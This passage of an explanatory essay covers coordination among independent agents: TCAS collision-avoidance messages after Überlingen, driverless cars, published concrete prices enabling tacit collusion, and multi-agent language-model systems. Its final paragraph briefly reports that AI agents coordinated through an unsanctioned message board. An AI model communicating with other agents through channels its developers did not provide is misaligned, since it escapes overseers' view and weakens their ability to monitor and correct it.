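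A similar mismatch had happened over Japan 17 months earlier. A controller told a Boeing 747 to descend while TCAS was advising it to climb, and the crew obeyed the controller. The other aircraft, a DC-10, followed its own advisory to descend. The pilots saw each other in time and swerved, but the abrupt manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

### New rules and new software

In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. The FAA's booklet sets the same priority and says that ICAO's documents contain similar guidance. A controller who learns that a crew is following an advisory must not give them a contrary instruction. When both crews follow these rules, each can predict what the other will do without speaking to them.

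The priority rule still depends on pilots obeying it, so engineers also changed the software. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen used, could reverse its advisories if the first ones weren't working, but only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost level with each other, so they never met this condition.

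Version 7.1 detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending while staying within 100 feet of each other in altitude. It then tells the crew that has been following its advisory to reverse, and changes the other crew's advisory to match what they are already doing. It does this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach. The devices therefore abandon their agreed plan when one crew isn't following it. EUROCONTROL reports eight other cases of this kind in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen. Some such cases can arise without any disobedience, because the other aircraft may not have TCAS.

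Version 7.1 also replaced the message "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but without specifying this, and some pilots did the opposite. A study of French airspace found 15 such mistakes in 2004 and 2005. The new message, "Level off, level off", sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary, but it is much harder to misunderstand.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011), as amended, requires version 7.1 of TCAS or a newer system, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. TCAS follows hand-written rules, whereas ACAS Xa looks up the best action in a large table that its developers calculated in advance from a statistical model of air traffic. Aircraft with different systems can still coordinate because both systems use the same set of messages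 and the same rule for responding to them. Neither system needs information about how the other chooses its advisories.

### How much of the safety comes from the messages

Safety studies cited by the FAA estimate that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few. The estimate depends on pilots responding the way TCAS was designed for. It also covers everything TCAS does, including detecting the other aircraft and warning the crew, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the messages between devices.

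These effects are also hard to separate using operating experience. EUROCONTROL found that in encounters involving aircraft with TCAS, both crews received a resolution advisory only 16% of the time. In 80% of encounters only one crew did, so there was no second manoeuvre that could conflict with the first. Comparing encounters between two equipped aircraft with those where only one has TCAS wouldn't isolate the effect of the messages, because aircraft without TCAS are often smaller and slower, and may fly in different airspace.

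Collisions are also too rare for ordinary trials to show whether the advice saves lives. Piedmont Airlines tested early versions for about 900 hours in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots, and for about 1,200 hours in 1987, with the displays visible. Katz (2025) plots the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions since 1970 on a scale that stops at 0.1 per million flight hours. Even at that rate, one would expect only 0.0002 collisions in the trials' 2,100 hours. The trials could still show whether the advice was suitable.

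Long-term trends cover enough flights, but they reflect too many causes to isolate the effect of TCAS. The United States made TCAS compulsory in 1993 and Europe in 2000, while airspace design, radar and controllers' own warning systems were also changing. The chart's ten-year moving average further blurs the effect of any single change. The Überlingen investigation is better evidence of how coordination can fail because it timed every instruction and response to the second, but a single accident cannot show how often the messages succeed.

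### Cars that meet at a junction

Drivers usually settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, which a driverless car can't do. Hayler and colleagues call driverless cars a classic real-world example of coordination between strangers, because companies such as Waymo, Tesla and Wayve develop them independently and put them on the same roads. In one of their test games, agents have to settle who goes first through a narrow tunnel. The researchers note that Waymo's cars have had the same difficulty in real traffic. The standoff in Miami Beach resembles this problem, although its cause is unknown.

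Adding a signal doesn't necessarily help agents coordinate. In 2024, people living near a Waymo car park in San Francisco complained that the cars honked at one another at night. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle came too close, which is a useful warning to a human driver. In a car park full of driverless cars, the honking had little use and woke the neighbours, and Waymo changed the software.

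Cars can also exchange radio messages about their position and speed. A trial that began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2012 fitted nearly 3,000 vehicles with this technology and showed that cars of different makes could use it to warn their drivers of danger. In 2017, US regulators proposed requiring it in new cars, but they withdrew the proposal in 2023. A buyer gains little from such a radio while few other cars have one, much as a stag hunter gains nothing by turning up alone. If 10% of cars have one and cars meet at random, only 1% of encounters are between two equipped cars, compared with 25% if half of cars have one.

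Another approach is to fit cars with displays that show pedestrians what the car is about to do. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (2019), De Clercq and colleagues found that people in virtual reality felt safe to cross for more of the time when a car that was giving way signalled this with a display. But in *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Kaleefathullah and colleagues let people get used to a reliable display in a simulator, then had it signal that the car would give way when it didn't. Some participants stepped into the car's path. They might have been more careful if they had judged by the car's speed alone.

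Trials like these can isolate the effect of a display, but only on a simulated street where nobody can get hurt. On real streets, bystanders film two cars that are stuck and ignore the thousands that pass without trouble, so their videos can't be used to estimate how often coordination fails. Companies also change their cars' driving, maps and signals together, so it's hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

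### When sellers can see one another's prices

Coordination between drivers also benefits the people around them, but when sellers coordinate, their customers may pay higher prices. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) studies an attempt to make a market more competitive through transparency. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions of the country, hoping that buyers would shop around. Instead, average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year.

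Concrete has to reach the building site before it sets, so each buyer can choose from only a few nearby suppliers. The suppliers would all earn more if none cut prices, but each can win customers with a secret discount, which its rivals would see if prices were published.

Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter, if cooperating stands for keeping prices high and defecting for offering a discount. A seller there expects 7.5 from keeping prices high, but only 7 from a discount that the rival notices after one round and answers by cutting prices for good. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the seller collects the defector's payoff of 4 twice before the price war, which is worth 5 from then on. With a 0.6 chance of another round each time, the seller expects

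4 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.36 × 5 = 8.2.

When sellers are slow to detect each other's discounts, secret discounts are worth offering and high prices are hard to sustain. Publishing prices could shorten the delay enough to remove the temptation to discount, even if the sellers never talk to each other. These firms collude by observing each other's actions, whereas programs that read each other's code can collude before either has acted.

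Albæk and colleagues considered whether prices had instead risen because business was picking up or because suppliers were already producing as much as they could. They concluded that neither explained much of the increase, and that publication had probably weakened competition.

Their explanation for why buyers paid more under a policy meant to help them is plausible. But the evidence comes from one small industry, and the regions were not chosen at random for publication. Publication could also have raised prices without helping sellers to coordinate. A supplier that gives one builder a discount may have to offer the same to every other builder who reads about it, so it has a reason to refuse discounts even if it ignores its rivals. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence about whether suppliers were responding to competitors or customers.

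### Language-model agents at work

Companies that want agents from different developers to work together need something like the shared messages of TCAS. Google released one such standard, the Agent2Agent protocol, in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent that uses the protocol publishes an "agent card", a short file that gives its name, web address and skills, the kinds of data it accepts, and how other agents should identify themselves. Another agent can read the card and send the first agent a task. The two then exchange messages that may include text, files or structured data, and the agent doing the work reports whether the task is in progress, finished or failed. It can also reject the task or ask for more information.

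The protocol is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal reasoning, so an agent card shows only a small part of an agent's policy. Other agents can learn from the card that an agent books flights, but not which flight it will choose when the cheapest one arrives too late. The protocol also leaves open how agents should divide a job, which of them gives way when their plans clash, and what happens if one breaks a promise. TCAS can settle such questions in advance because its devices only have to choose between up and down, but a protocol for every kind of task can't, so developers have to add their own rules.

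*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans an investigation and gives parts of it to subagents, which search for information at the same time. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and the subagents distracted one another with too many updates. Short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" also led to duplicated work. In one case, a subagent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

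Anthropic's developers responded by having the lead agent give each subagent a goal, a format for its answer, advice on which tools and sources to use, and clear limits on its task. They also told the lead agent how many subagents to use for questions of different difficulty. Even so, the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another while they worked, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them until they finished.

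On Anthropic's own test of research questions, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent, but this doesn't show that the agents coordinated well. Anthropic says such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On another test, of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the differences in performance. Several agents may therefore do better mainly because they read more, provided they can work on separate parts of the question without consulting one another. Programming tasks have fewer parts that can be done separately, which may be why pairs of coding agents have so often done worse than one.

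Developers' reports are useful for learning what goes wrong, but they rarely isolate the cause. Anthropic changed its prompts, tools and division of labour as it went along, and didn't publish a comparison in which only the instructions to subagents differed. Companies choose which failures to describe. Developers also can't assume that their agents use only the channels provided. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.
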